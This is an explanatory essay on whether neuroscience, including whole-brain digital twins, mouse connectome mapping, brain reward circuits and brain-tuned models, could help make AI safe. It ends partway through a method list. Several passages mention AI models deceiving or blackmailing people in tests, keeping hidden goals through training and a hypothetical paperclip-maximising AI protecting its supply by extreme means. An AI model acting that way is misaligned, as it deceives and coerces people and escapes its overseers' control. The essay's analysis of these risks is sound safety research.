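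Automated judges could make the test cheaper, but developers might then train animals to exploit the judges' mistakes. The test also measures only behaviour, which can be misleading, as with the worm brain that appeared to walk a fly's body. Mineault and colleagues would add tests of how a twin learns, what it fails to learn, and whether a new skill interferes with an old one. Zador and colleagues devised the test to speed up AI progress, so passing it would primarily indicate capability and only indirectly indicate safety.

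### Could brain data narrow the options to safe ones?

Mineault and colleagues' safety argument assumes that only a small share of all possible systems that behave intelligently would behave in ways compatible with human life. Every constraint on a system's design rules out some possible systems. Training a system to match brain activity, giving it a body, building in a connectome or making it reproduce cause and effect in the brain might leave a smaller set with a larger share of safe systems.

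The set also has to shrink in the right direction. If S means that a system is safe and C that it meets the constraint, then

P(S | C) = P(S) · P(C | S) / P(C)

Suppose 1% of intelligent systems are safe. If half of the safe systems meet the constraint but only 5% of all systems do, then 10% of the systems that meet it are safe. If 5% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe systems meet it, the constraint rules out 95% of systems, but the safe share stays at 1%. Human brains also produce aggression and a desire for power, so a constraint to match them could keep some unsafe systems along with the safe ones.

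There is some evidence that constraints lead models towards the right mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used ERA's search method on a simulated zebrafish, whose inner workings the researchers could check. Without further constraints, the search found models that predicted activity well by relying on statistical shortcuts. When given wiring diagrams, it recovered the circuit's real causal connections. Real brains will be harder, because their maps are incomplete and nobody has the correct answer to compare with. It is also hard to determine a model's parameters uniquely from passive recordings, as the LessWrong post *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* points out.

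These results concern accuracy, and a model can accurately copy an unsafe animal. To test the safety argument directly, researchers could train several agents to the same level of skill, some with brain data, some with a realistic body, some with both and some with neither. A control group would receive brain data matched to the wrong moments. Researchers would then put all the agents in unfamiliar situations and compare how often they took dangerous risks or harmed others. If brain data made no difference to these rates, the argument would be much weaker.

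Mineault and colleagues say the assumptions behind the argument are hard to evaluate. Embodied twins use much the same networks and training methods as language models, so their safety depends on how much the extra constraints matter. Nobody can survey all possible intelligent systems to find out. Animal experiments could show whether a twin explores as cautiously as a rat, but not whether it would share human values. The recordings needed for a human twin don't exist, since single-neuron recordings in people cover only a tiny share of the brain's cells.

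The roadmap gives another reason to build virtual animals. Scientists could use them to try out experiments and generate hypotheses before working with living ones. This would be useful even if the narrowing argument is false, but it would help AI safety only through what neuroscientists then discovered.

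## Mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain

Recordings show what neurons do, but modellers need a connectome to know how they connect. Researchers have already mapped the connectomes of the worm and the fruit fly. The mouse is a natural next step because its brain is built much more like a human's, and some researchers hope its reward circuits will suggest better ways to train AI. Mapping a mouse brain is a far bigger job, since it has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's and is about 6,500 times the size, according to *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024).

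### From a block of tissue to a wiring diagram

The standard method uses electron microscopes and has five main steps:

1. Technicians preserve the brain, stain it with heavy metals so that cell membranes stand out, set it in resin and cut it into slices about 40 nanometres thick. A cubic millimetre yields about 25,000 slices.
2. Electron microscopes photograph every slice at a resolution of a few nanometres. They need this resolution because the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are less than 100 nanometres wide.
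3. Alignment software shifts and warps the images until each cell's outline in one slice matches its outline in the next. Zanichelli and colleagues describe misalignment as a dominant cause of errors in the later steps.
4. Segmentation software works out which pixels belong to the same cell. In one common approach, a neural network estimates how likely each pair of nearby pixels is to lie inside the same neuron. A second program groups strongly linked pixels into fragments, and fragments into neurons.
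5. People proofread the result by comparing the reconstructed shapes with the images and correcting the mistakes.

Other programs find the synapses and note which two neurons each one joins.

Proofreaders look for two kinds of mistake, which *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) calls split errors and merge errors. A split error breaks one neuron into two pieces, so the map loses the connections beyond the break. A merge error joins two unrelated neurons and gives the map connections that don't exist.

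The images also need a lot of storage. Boergens, Berning and colleagues (2017) calculated that images of a cubic millimetre of brain would take up 0.3 petabytes (300,000 gigabytes) if each voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, were 15 nanometres across. Images of a whole mouse brain would take up 110 petabytes. Halving the width of the voxels would multiply both figures by eight.

### A cubic millimetre of visual cortex

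The best-known map of mouse cortex comes from the MICrONS consortium, which used calcium imaging to record about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex as the mouse watched videos. The researchers then sliced roughly a cubic millimetre of the same tissue and imaged it with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. By matching cells between the two sets of images, the researchers could compare what a neuron responds to with what it connects to.

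The researchers found that neurons with similar responses connect more often than one would expect from how close their fibres run. To describe the responses, they used a digital twin that separates the visual features a neuron prefers from the part of the scene it responds to. Once they had allowed for distance, only the features helped to predict which neurons were connected. A rule like this could help modellers estimate wiring that nobody has mapped, though it gives only the probability that two particular neurons are connected.

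The dataset also shows how much work remains after the software has finished. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) notes that lost slices forced the MICrONS team to divide the volume and reconstruct the parts separately. In the largest part, proofreaders made more than a million edits to produce about 1,500 finished cells, or about 670 edits per cell. The finished cells are less than 1% of all the cells in the volume.

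### Why proofreading costs so much

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, according to Asimov Press. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of images, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

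Mineault and colleagues infer from the same report that proofreading would take 0.3 million to 1 million person-years and over 97% of the budget. These figures are consistent if proofreaders earn $10 an hour and work 2,000 hours a year. But the 97% seems to leave out computing. Payne's version of the estimate includes $800 million for alignment and segmentation, which would lower proofreading's share to 86–95%.

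The labour estimate looks plausible next to other figures. Correcting FlyWire's map took 33 person-years. Scaling that by the number of neurons gives about 16,500 person-years for a mouse, but mouse neurons are much longer and software can go wrong in more places along them. Scaling by brain size instead gives about 215,000 person-years, not far below Wellcome's lower figure. Zanichelli and colleagues put the work on the local branches of one mouse cortical neuron's axon at about 40 hours. At that rate, 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million person-years and cost $28 billion. This is probably too high, because these axons are among the hardest structures to trace and many mouse neurons are simpler.

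Proofreading takes so long because even a low error rate adds up over a long axon. If errors occur at random, at an average of λ per millimetre, the chance that a stretch of length L has none is

P = e^(−λL)

At λ = 0.76 errors per mm, about the best rate anyone has reported for mouse cortex, software traces an average of 1.3 mm between errors. It would trace a 10 mm axon without error about once in 2,000 attempts. To trace half of such axons without error, it would need an error rate about one-eleventh as high.

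### Enlarging the tissue

An ordinary light microscope can't separate two objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, so the fibres in brain tissue blur together. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by making the tissue bigger. Researchers soak the tissue in chemicals that form a gel inside it. They attach the tissue's proteins to the gel and add water, which makes the gel swell and carry the proteins apart evenly. If the tissue becomes five times as long in every direction, the microscope can separate details that were originally about 50 nanometres apart. If it becomes twenty times as long, the limit is about 12 nanometres.

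*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025) describes a way to map every neuron in a piece of tissue, together with its synapses, with a light microscope. Images from light microscopes had previously been too blurred for this, and the method overcomes the problem by expanding the tissue and densely labelling its cells. Light microscopes can also show which molecules are present at a synapse, which electron microscopes can't do directly.

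Payne expects expansion combined with light-sheet microscopes to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost. Clear, swollen tissue can also be cut into thicker slices, so fewer cuts can damage an axon. But volume grows with the cube of the expansion, so a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would swell to about four litres at twentyfold expansion. Laboratories would have to image all of it while keeping track of where each piece belongs. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) think that mouse connectomes could soon become feasible, but that none of the imaging technologies is fully mature.

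### Giving each neuron a barcode

Expansion makes imaging cheaper, but people still have to correct the tracing. PRISM, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio and its collaborators, is meant to reduce that work by labelling neurons before imaging. Park and colleagues injected a mouse's hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, with a mixture of viruses carrying genes for 18 protein tags. Each neuron took up a random selection. The tags spread through the whole cell, so two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron.

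To read the combinations, the team expanded the tissue fivefold and stained it with antibodies that stick to particular tags. They imaged a few tags at a time, washed the antibodies off and repeated the process, for 12 rounds in all. Software then combined the barcodes with the shapes of the cells to decide where one neuron ended and the next began, and afterwards rejoined broken fragments whose barcodes matched.

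Park and colleagues tested this on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of tissue, in which they found about 9 million synapses. The barcodes reduced the edits needed from 1,466 to 690, and the length of neuron that software could trace without an error rose about eightfold. In simulations, the software could also reconnect fibres across gaps of up to hundreds of micrometres, which would help when a slice is damaged or lost.

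These gains are smaller than they sound. The comparison was with software that used only one fluorescent colour from the same tissue, so it doesn't show how PRISM would compare with the best electron microscopy. Only 146 of the 298 cell bodies in the volume had a barcode, and the method doesn't help with the rest. A complete map would also require every neuron to be visible, which the team leaves to future work. Proofreaders would still have to make half the edits.

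Two neurons can also end up with the same barcode. Eighteen tags allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 combinations, but some are much more common than others. If each tag reaches a share p of the cells independently, the chance that two neurons match on all n tags is

(p² + (1 − p)²)ⁿ

In the experiment, each tag reached about 22% of the labelled cells, which gives a chance of about 1 in 1,900 that two random cells share a barcode. Of the labelled cells, 80% had a barcode that no other cell in the volume shared. Park and colleagues suggest that 30 tags could give every cell in the mouse brain a unique barcode. But if each tag still reached only 22% of cells, each of 70 million neurons would share its barcode with about 230 others on average. If each tag reached half of the cells, that average would fall to about 0.07. The method could work even if some neurons share a barcode, because matches do less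 harm when the neurons are far apart, and differences in brightness help to distinguish them.

### Judging neurons by their shape

Google's PATHFINDER works on ordinary electron-microscope images and needs no barcodes. It starts with a segmentation that breaks neurons into many small fragments, because joining fragments is easier than separating neurons that the software has wrongly merged. For each possible join, a neural network assesses whether the resulting shape looks like part of a real neuron. The program then searches for the best overall combination of joins.

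The developers tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex that people had already proofread. They reported that it made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best system. They also estimated that people could proofread a mouse brain up to 84 times faster than in earlier estimates.

The network that judges shapes needs examples of both good and bad joins to learn from, but proofread neurons are scarce. In *MoGen*, Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second network to generate artificial fragments. They made 126 million implausible shapes and used them to replace 10% of the bad examples in the training data. Errors fell by 4.4%, from 0.795 to 0.760 per millimetre of axon. Replacing a larger share worked less well.

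The team estimates that this small improvement would save up to 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain. If 4.4% of the work is 157 person-years, the whole brain would take about 3,600. Asimov Press gives a proofreading speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour for PATHFINDER, or about 3,700 person-years for 500 cubic millimetres. The essay attributes this speed to the software, but the close match between the two totals suggests it is the speed of a person correcting the software's output. At $10 an hour, the work would cost a little over $70 million, compared with Wellcome's $7 billion to $21 billion.

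That would be an enormous saving, but it depends on proofreaders working very quickly. According to Rieger and colleagues, a cubic millimetre of cortex contains several kilometres of wiring. If we assume 3 km per cubic millimetre, a whole brain would have more than a billion errors, which leaves proofreaders just over 20 seconds for each. At 40 hours and 670 edits per neuron, the MICrONS proofreaders probably needed about three and a half minutes per edit, including the time spent looking for mistakes. At that speed, fixing PATHFINDER's errors would take about 34,000 person-years and cost roughly $700 million. Proofreaders could probably ignore some of the errors, but other parts of the brain may be harder to trace than a well-imaged block of cortex.

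Other groups are automating particular parts of proofreading. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on people's corrections to the map of a male fly. They estimate that it could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading task for 20% of the cost. The system also automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons. That work would have taken a person four years, but it made the map's connections only 1.3 percentage points more complete. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time with a method that needs no additional training. These savings are useful, but a mouse brain needs a reduction of around a hundredfold.

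### What a mouse brain would cost

More recent estimates are far below Wellcome's. Payne, who leads E11 Bio, predicts that costs will fall at least a hundredfold. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, ask the US Congress for $150 million to map five small mammal brains. Some people cite an even lower figure of $7 million for each additional brain, after a laboratory spends $10 million on equipment.

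| Estimate | Cost of one mouse brain | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading | 20 electron microscopes for about five years; people correct the errors |
| Payne | At least 100 times less than with electron microscopy; later brains might cost tens of millions or even $10 million | Expansion, barcodes and cheaper segmentation; very little human proofreading |
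| Asimov Press | $100 million | About five years; twentyfold expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER |
| Marblestone and Payne | $30 million on average | Five brains in five years; $50 million for equipment and $100 million for running costs |
| Lowest figure | $7 million for each additional brain | $10 million already spent on equipment |

The estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of human work. If people had to correct PATHFINDER's output at the speed its figures imply, proofreading would cost more than $70 million. That is over 70% of the $100 million Asimov Press estimate and more than twice the $30 million budget per brain. The $7 million figure would pay for only about 350 person-years of work, even if nothing else cost money. The lower estimates therefore require barcodes and shape-based software to work well together, and nobody has yet published a test of the combination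 on a large piece of tissue.

Even without proofreading, imaging, alignment and segmentation would still cost $1.1 billion in Payne's version of Wellcome's estimate. If imaging became ten times cheaper and segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper, as Payne expects, that would fall to about $38 million to $110 million. Payne also estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost over $1 billion, so a cheap project would have to process the images as they arrived and discard most of the original data.

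The timetable is also ambitious. In December 2024 Payne aimed to increase the imaged volume about tenfold each year and map a whole mouse brain within five years. The first PRISM preprint, planned for early 2025, appeared that September and covered 0.01 cubic millimetres. A whole brain is 50,000 times larger, so reaching it at the planned rate would take nearly five more years, until mid-2030. Januszewski and Rieger, who work on PATHFINDER, wrote in April 2026 that reconstructing whole mammal brains "remains far out of reach". They have less reason to promise a quick result than a project seeking funds does. Nobody has yet shown that tenfold annual growth is possible.

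### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 million cubic millimetres. If an array of four electron microscopes can image one cubic millimetre in five weeks, each cubic millimetre takes 20 microscope-weeks and the whole brain takes 26 million, or about 500,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require about 50,000 microscopes running continuously. Wellcome's assumptions for the mouse imply imaging about twice as fast, which would still require about 26,000 microscopes.

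The data would be just as hard to manage. *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* (Marini, 2024) reports that one cubic millimetre of human brain required 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole human brain at the same resolution would produce about 1.8 million petabytes. Proofreading it at PATHFINDER's rate for the mouse would take almost 10 million person-years and cost about $190 billion, even at $10 an hour. Faster microscopes could reduce the imaging time, but a human connectome would be affordable only if software were accurate enough that people could leave nearly all of its work unchecked.

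## The brain's reward circuits as a guide to training AI

A complete map of a mouse brain would include the circuits that reward the animal for eating, exploring and socialising, and some researchers want the map mainly for those circuits. Developers also train AI systems with rewards, but often struggle to choose rewards that produce the behaviour they intended. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has developed a detailed account of how the brain's rewards might help with this problem.

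### A learning part and a steering part

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes distinguishes brain circuits that learn during an animal's lifetime from circuits that evolution has largely fixed. He calls the first group the Learning Subsystem and estimates that it makes up about 96% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless at first, much like those of an untrained artificial network, but it gradually builds a model of the world. The second group, the Steering Subsystem, consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain. It controls innate reflexes and sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

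On this account, people and squirrels learn different things largely because their innate circuits reward different things. A reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so animals evolved intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth and play.

Innate circuits can't contain concepts that an animal will only learn later. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone, gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. No gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular signal from the steering part, such as the signal to laugh or to cry. Byrnes hasn't settled the exact algorithm,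 but a simple version would be

p = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + η(s − p)aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron i in the learning part, p is the prediction, s is the signal the steering part sends, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose one neuron is active (a = 1) whenever a baby plays peekaboo, the game always makes the baby laugh (s = 1), and η is 0.1. The prediction rises from 0 to 0.65 after 10 games and 0.96 after 30. The steering part can then respond to the prediction, although it contains no concept of the game. Older children and adults could come to laugh at jokes in the same way.

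### Evidence for the division

Recent atlases of the mouse brain classify neurons by the genes they use. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many more types of neuron than the cortex and cerebellum, despite having far fewer neurons. They suggest that the cortex and cerebellum, which support learning, grew by repeating the same few circuits, while each innate behaviour needed specialised cells.

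Several independent groups produced the atlases, but this interpretation owes a lot to Byrnes, whom the two researchers thank for the idea and for help with the writing. Their article has not been peer reviewed. The brainstem also controls the body directly, so many of the cell types may serve reflexes and have nothing to do with rewards. Swallowing, for instance, requires the brainstem to move dozens of muscles in a precise order while keeping food out of the airway.

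Stimulating cells provides more direct evidence. In rodents, activating specific groups of cells deep in the brain can cause thirst, itching or nausea. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals reunite. Chen and Macosko also cite case studies of people who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. Stimulating these deep structures can therefore produce social emotions, but an electrode can also excite fibres that lead elsewhere, so the emotions may not originate there.

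There is less evidence for Thought Assessors. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. These neurons send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body, which suggests a brain can use many teaching signals at once. Byrnes expects a human brain to have hundreds or thousands of assessors, but nobody has yet identified one for a concept like friendship.

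### Why kindness would need its own circuits

Byrnes argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. He points to highly intelligent people with unusual social instincts who can answer questions about ethics correctly but don't care about behaving ethically. If intelligence doesn't require kindness, developers could build a capable brain-like AI that isn't kind.

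Byrnes thinks this would happen by default. Developers would have to build in whatever drives the system needs in order to learn, probably including curiosity. They would then add drives that suit their own purposes, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. A drive to care about people would be optional, and nobody knows how to write one.

*Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* describes two possible solutions, which Byrnes calls preliminary. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In "Controlled AGI", developers try to shape directly what the system wants. In "Social-instinct AGI", they work out how the innate drives behind human social behaviour operate and build all but the harmful ones into the system.

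The example of people who lack compassion supports the claim that intelligence can exist without kindness. It is weaker evidence that kindness comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem, since such people may also differ from others in their cortex or upbringing. Removing harmful drives could also be difficult. Byrnes counts jealousy and the desire for status among the social instincts, and the circuits behind them may overlap with those behind compassion.

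### What a map of the reward circuits would add

Marblestone and Payne use a similar argument to justify public funding for mapping five small mammal brains. They start from the fact that nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal. Researchers have traced parts of it, however. Mineault and colleagues report that the pathways for food are relatively well understood, partly because obesity drugs target them, while those for affection and parental care are not.

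Their next premise, that existing maps of mammalian cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, is also correct. The MICrONS map covers visual cortex and the PRISM experiment used the hippocampus, and both areas belong to Byrnes's learning part. However, this premise only justifies mapping the deep structures, not the rest of the brain. The best reason to map the whole brain is that the reward circuits receive signals from many other areas. The project would begin with a pilot volume of ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain. Taking this volume from the hypothalamus and brainstem would test the idea early and cheaply.

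Marblestone and Payne also argue that AI developers need better ways to design rewards. Language models learn partly from human ratings of their answers, and the two researchers think this changes a model's behaviour but seems to leave its hidden goals untouched. They cite tests in which models deceived or blackmailed people. These tests show that training can fail, but not that it never changes a model's goals. Rewards copied from a brain could have the same problem, because human reward circuits also produce some people who only pretend to care about others.

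The last step in their argument is that the maps would provide a "reference design" for artificial motivation. This is the weakest step. Suppose a map showed that neuron A excites a dopamine neuron and neuron B inhibits it. A modeller might write the reward as

r = w_A·a − w_B·b

where a and b are the activity of the two neurons and the synapse counts suggest rough values for the weights. But the map wouldn't show what makes A fire. It might respond to the warmth of a littermate or the smell of milk, and an engineer would need to know which before writing an equivalent reward for an AI. To find out, experimenters would have to record from A and manipulate it in living animals, and the hypothalamus lies too deep for a microscope to see through a window in the skull.

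A wiring diagram also omits much of the chemistry. The deep structures use dozens of neuropeptide signalling systems, and the fly model failed to predict the role of Usnea neurons probably because it lacked such signals. Marblestone and Payne plan to label the major neurotransmitters and cell types, which would help. But innate drives change in strength with puberty, body fat and social rank, so a single map would capture only one version of the reward function.

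Comparing species might narrow the search. The five brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. A circuit found only in the vole might help to explain pair bonding, but the four species also differ in many other ways. If each feature of the wiring were equally likely to be present or absent in each species, about 1 in 16 features would appear only in the vole by chance. Asterisk suggests comparing related species with different social instincts, which should reduce false leads. For example, a vole species that doesn't form pairs would be a better comparison for the prairie vole than a tree shrew.

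Even an accurate copy of a reward function can fail when conditions change. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day. The plants they eat grow according to temperature, so as the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time. Human appetites evolved when sugar was scarce, and now lead many people to eat too much of it. A powerful AI could change its surroundings far more than caribou or people have, and might find ways to satisfy a social drive without helping anyone. Engineers could therefore use a brain map to form hypotheses about good rewards, but would have to test them as carefully as rewards they had invented themselves.

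### Inferring what the brain optimises

Researchers can also look for the brain's goals in its activity and behaviour. Mineault and colleagues describe several ways to infer its loss functions, the quantities its learning tends to reduce. They find loss functions attractive to copy because a goal written as a formula can work on any hardware.

In one method, researchers train artificial networks on different tasks (called task-driven networks), give them the same stimuli as an animal or person, and compare their internal activity with recordings from the brain. If the network trained on one task matches best, the brain may have learned a similar task. This approach has worked well for the visual cortex, whose representations resemble those of networks trained to recognise objects.

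But a good match between a network and the brain does not identify the brain's goal. In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues cite, researchers used networks to predict the brain responses of people listening to English podcasts. A language model trained to predict the next word did no better than a network trained to translate German into English, although the listeners spoke only English. Both tasks probably teach a network useful features of language, so the result can't show which task, if either, the brain performs. Similarity scores for vision models have also barely risen in six years across nine datasets. Mineault and colleagues recommend testing models on stimuli for which the models' predictions differ.

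For rewards, researchers can use the activity of dopamine neurons. Many of these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between what an animal expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the future reward the animal expects from its current situation s, V(s′) is what it expects from the next situation, r is the reward it receives in between, and γ is slightly below 1 because later rewards count for less. Rearranging the equation gives the reward:

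r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

If δ is 0.2, V(s) is 0.5, V(s′) is 0.6 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 0.16. If the researcher overestimates V(s′) by 0.1, the calculated reward falls to 0.07, less than half the true value. Researchers could in principle reconstruct V from a long record of δ, because animals use these errors to update their expectations, but different dopamine neurons carry different signals, and these change with hunger and other internal states.

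Songbirds provide the clearest example of an abstract reward. A young bird memorises the song of an older tutor and then practises its own version thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when the song sounds better than expected and less often when it sounds worse. Brain areas that have learned the tutor's song make this evaluation and send it to the dopamine system. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. The bird is born with the tendency to copy a tutor but learns the standard it uses to judge its own song.

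This shows how a brain can turn something it has learned into a reward. Researchers could recognise the signal because they could compare each song with the tutor's. A similar signal for kindness would be harder to recognise because they have no equivalent standard against which to compare a kind act.

Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it the best choice. This problem has no unique solution. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Even for a meaningful reward r, the formula

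r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

gives another reward with the same best behaviour for any ordinary function Φ that assigns a number to each situation.

Mistaken beliefs add to the ambiguity. A mouse that avoids a corner may dislike it or may wrongly think there is no food there. Motives are also hard to separate. Someone who returns a lost wallet in front of witnesses may value honesty or fear getting caught, and only their behaviour in private would distinguish the two. This is the main difficulty for AI safety, because a reward that explains past behaviour could lead to quite different behaviour in a new situation. Mineault and colleagues suggest combining behavioural data with recordings from dopamine neurons to rule out some of the possible rewards, which few researchers have tried.

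Many of the brain's rewards are also homeostatic, which means that they depend on what the body already has. A simple model measures a need as the squared distance from a target h\*, so that the reward for moving from level h₁ to h₂ is

r = (h\* − h₁)² − (h\* − h₂)²

If an animal's target is 10 units of water, drinking two units earns it a reward of 20 when it has 4 units, but −4 when it already has 10. Mineault and colleagues think similar rewards could restrain an AI that would destroy everything else to make as many paperclips as possible. Once it had enough paperclips, it would gain nothing by making more. But it might still take extreme measures to protect its supply, because the formula doesn't restrict how it reaches the target.

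### An evolutionary curriculum

Anthony Zador favours an alternative that doesn't require deciphering the brain's rewards. In the evolutionary curriculum that Mineault and colleagues describe, AI systems would learn skills in roughly the order animals evolved them, starting with movement and basic senses, then chasing and escaping, and later cooperation and tool use. Developers would still train them by adjusting weights to reduce a loss, which is much faster than waiting for random mutations.

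The aim is to avoid what the roadmap calls alien errors, mistakes that no person or animal would make. An image-recognition network may label a cow on sand as a camel because it has learned to rely on the background. A system that had first learned to pick out moving animals against many backgrounds might not make that mistake. The curriculum's social stages might also give AI systems instincts that Zador compares to those that helped people domesticate animals such as dogs.

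Each generation would pass on its abilities through a genomic bottleneck. Specifying every connection in a human brain could take as many as 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 6 billion bits, so the wiring could need roughly 170,000 times as much information as the genome contains. (The roadmap gives a factor of at least a million, apparently because it compares bits with bytes.) The genome must instead encode general rules for building a brain.

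Engineers can imitate this with a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. Connecting 1,000 units to 1,000 others takes a million weights. If the units come in 20 types and one rule covers each pair of types, 400 rules and a list of each unit's type are enough. One version of the algorithm uses the rules to set exact weights, while another draws the weights at random from ranges that the rules specify. Because there is no room to store every detail, training should find only general solutions. This may remove some strange errors, but it doesn't make kindness more likely, since a short rule could just as well produce aggression.

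Mineault and colleagues use a search problem to explain why intermediate stages might help. If reaching a good design requires 20 choices between left and right, there are 2²⁰, or about one million, possible paths. Four known waypoints would divide the route into five stages of four choices each. Each stage has 2⁴ = 16 possible paths, so a search would try at most 5 × 16 = 80 paths.

The saving depends on knowing the waypoints in advance. Otherwise, the search must cover 16⁴ = 65,536 possible sequences of four waypoints, each followed by 16 possible endings, which brings the total back to about one million. Biologists know roughly in which order many abilities evolved, but not which experiences made humans cooperative. Evolution also produced predators, rivals and parasites, so a training programme that imitated it could teach deception and violence along with cooperation. The curriculum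 replaces the search for the right reward circuits with a search for the right environments. Dogs may be a misleading example too, since people controlled their breeding over many generations and could remove dangerous animals.

### Language models, culture and capabilities

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which don't learn the way Byrnes thinks brains do, so his model of the brain may not apply to them. He expects that language models will fall short of general intelligence and that developers will turn to systems that learn continuously from rewards. Asterisk concedes that if language models do reach general intelligence, his model has little to contribute to AI safety.

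Chen and Macosko contrast the brain, whose many competing drives influence learning from the start, with language models, which developers usually train first and align afterwards using human ratings. They suggest that the brain's approach might inspire more varied rewards for language models. But this is only an analogy, and a language model has already absorbed a great deal about human values from text before it receives any rewards. Nobody has shown that it would benefit from rewards designed for a newborn animal.

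Critics might also say that people get their values from culture, and Byrnes agrees that culture supplies much of the content. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes someone who is proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses, either because the popular older children like them or because the person loves the films. The films come from culture, but Byrnes thinks the desire to impress other children has innate roots. The songbird is a simpler example, because learning its song requires both an instinct to copy and a tutor.

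This answers the claim that innate rewards don't matter, but a desire for approval can lead people to adopt cruel customs as easily as kind ones. An AI with human social drives might therefore develop very different values depending on whom it learned from, so developers would have to design its upbringing as well as its rewards.

Better knowledge of the brain could make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe. This objection applies especially to Zador's curriculum, because its promised benefits include learning from less data and acting more independently. Byrnes replies that the order of discovery matters, and he wants researchers to understand the innate social drives long before they understand how the cortex learns. He thinks wiring maps would help more with the drives. The wiring of the cortex mostly reflects what a particular animal has learned, and gives only indirect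 evidence of the learning method.

This is plausible, but Marblestone and Payne's maps would cover the cortex too, and anyone could use them. Marblestone and Payne also present the project as a way to strengthen American leadership in AI and improve computer chip design. Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first would fit Byrnes's reasoning better. It could still reveal how animals become curious, which developers might use to build more capable systems without adding any of the social drives.

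## Training AI systems on human brain data

Researchers could also record people's brain activity during a task and train an AI system to match it, which Mineault and colleagues call brain-informed process supervision. This would not require researchers to decipher the brain's reward circuits first.

Companies now train language models mostly on the products of human thought, such as text and ratings of answers. A system can sometimes imitate these products by using a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar situations. For example, a model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, but the same method turns 15/54 into 1/4, which is wrong. Process supervision rewards the steps that lead to an answer as well as the answer, so it would catch the faulty step.

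Ordinary process supervision requires people to write out or check every step, which is slow and expensive. People also can't always explain what they did. A driver who brakes just in time may not know what alerted them to the danger. Brain activity recorded while a person decides might contain the missing steps. Mineault and colleagues see uses for such recordings in moral judgement, social intuition, planning and states that people may hide, such as malice or insincere agreement.

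In the simplest version, which nearly all experiments so far have used, engineers train a model so that its internal activity resembles a person's brain activity while both process the same story or picture. The roadmap also describes a possible language model that, before writing each answer, generates "hidden brain tokens" that predict what a person's brain would do. A program that searches through possible moves in Go could learn to consider each move about as often as a human player does, judging by the player's brain activity.

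### Fine-tuning a speech model on brain scans

Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, worked with three families of speech model: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. Each model had about 90 million parameters. The recordings came from eight people who each listened to 27 stories from the Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling programme, for a total of 6.4 hours per person. The method has five steps:

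1. An fMRI scanner takes an image of the listener's brain about every two seconds. Each voxel of the image covers a small block of tissue.
2. Blood flow responds to neural activity with a delay, so the researchers allow for a lag of up to ten seconds when they match images with sound.
3. They keep only the voxels that respond consistently when a listener hears the same story again. This leaves 30,000 to 50,000 voxels per person.
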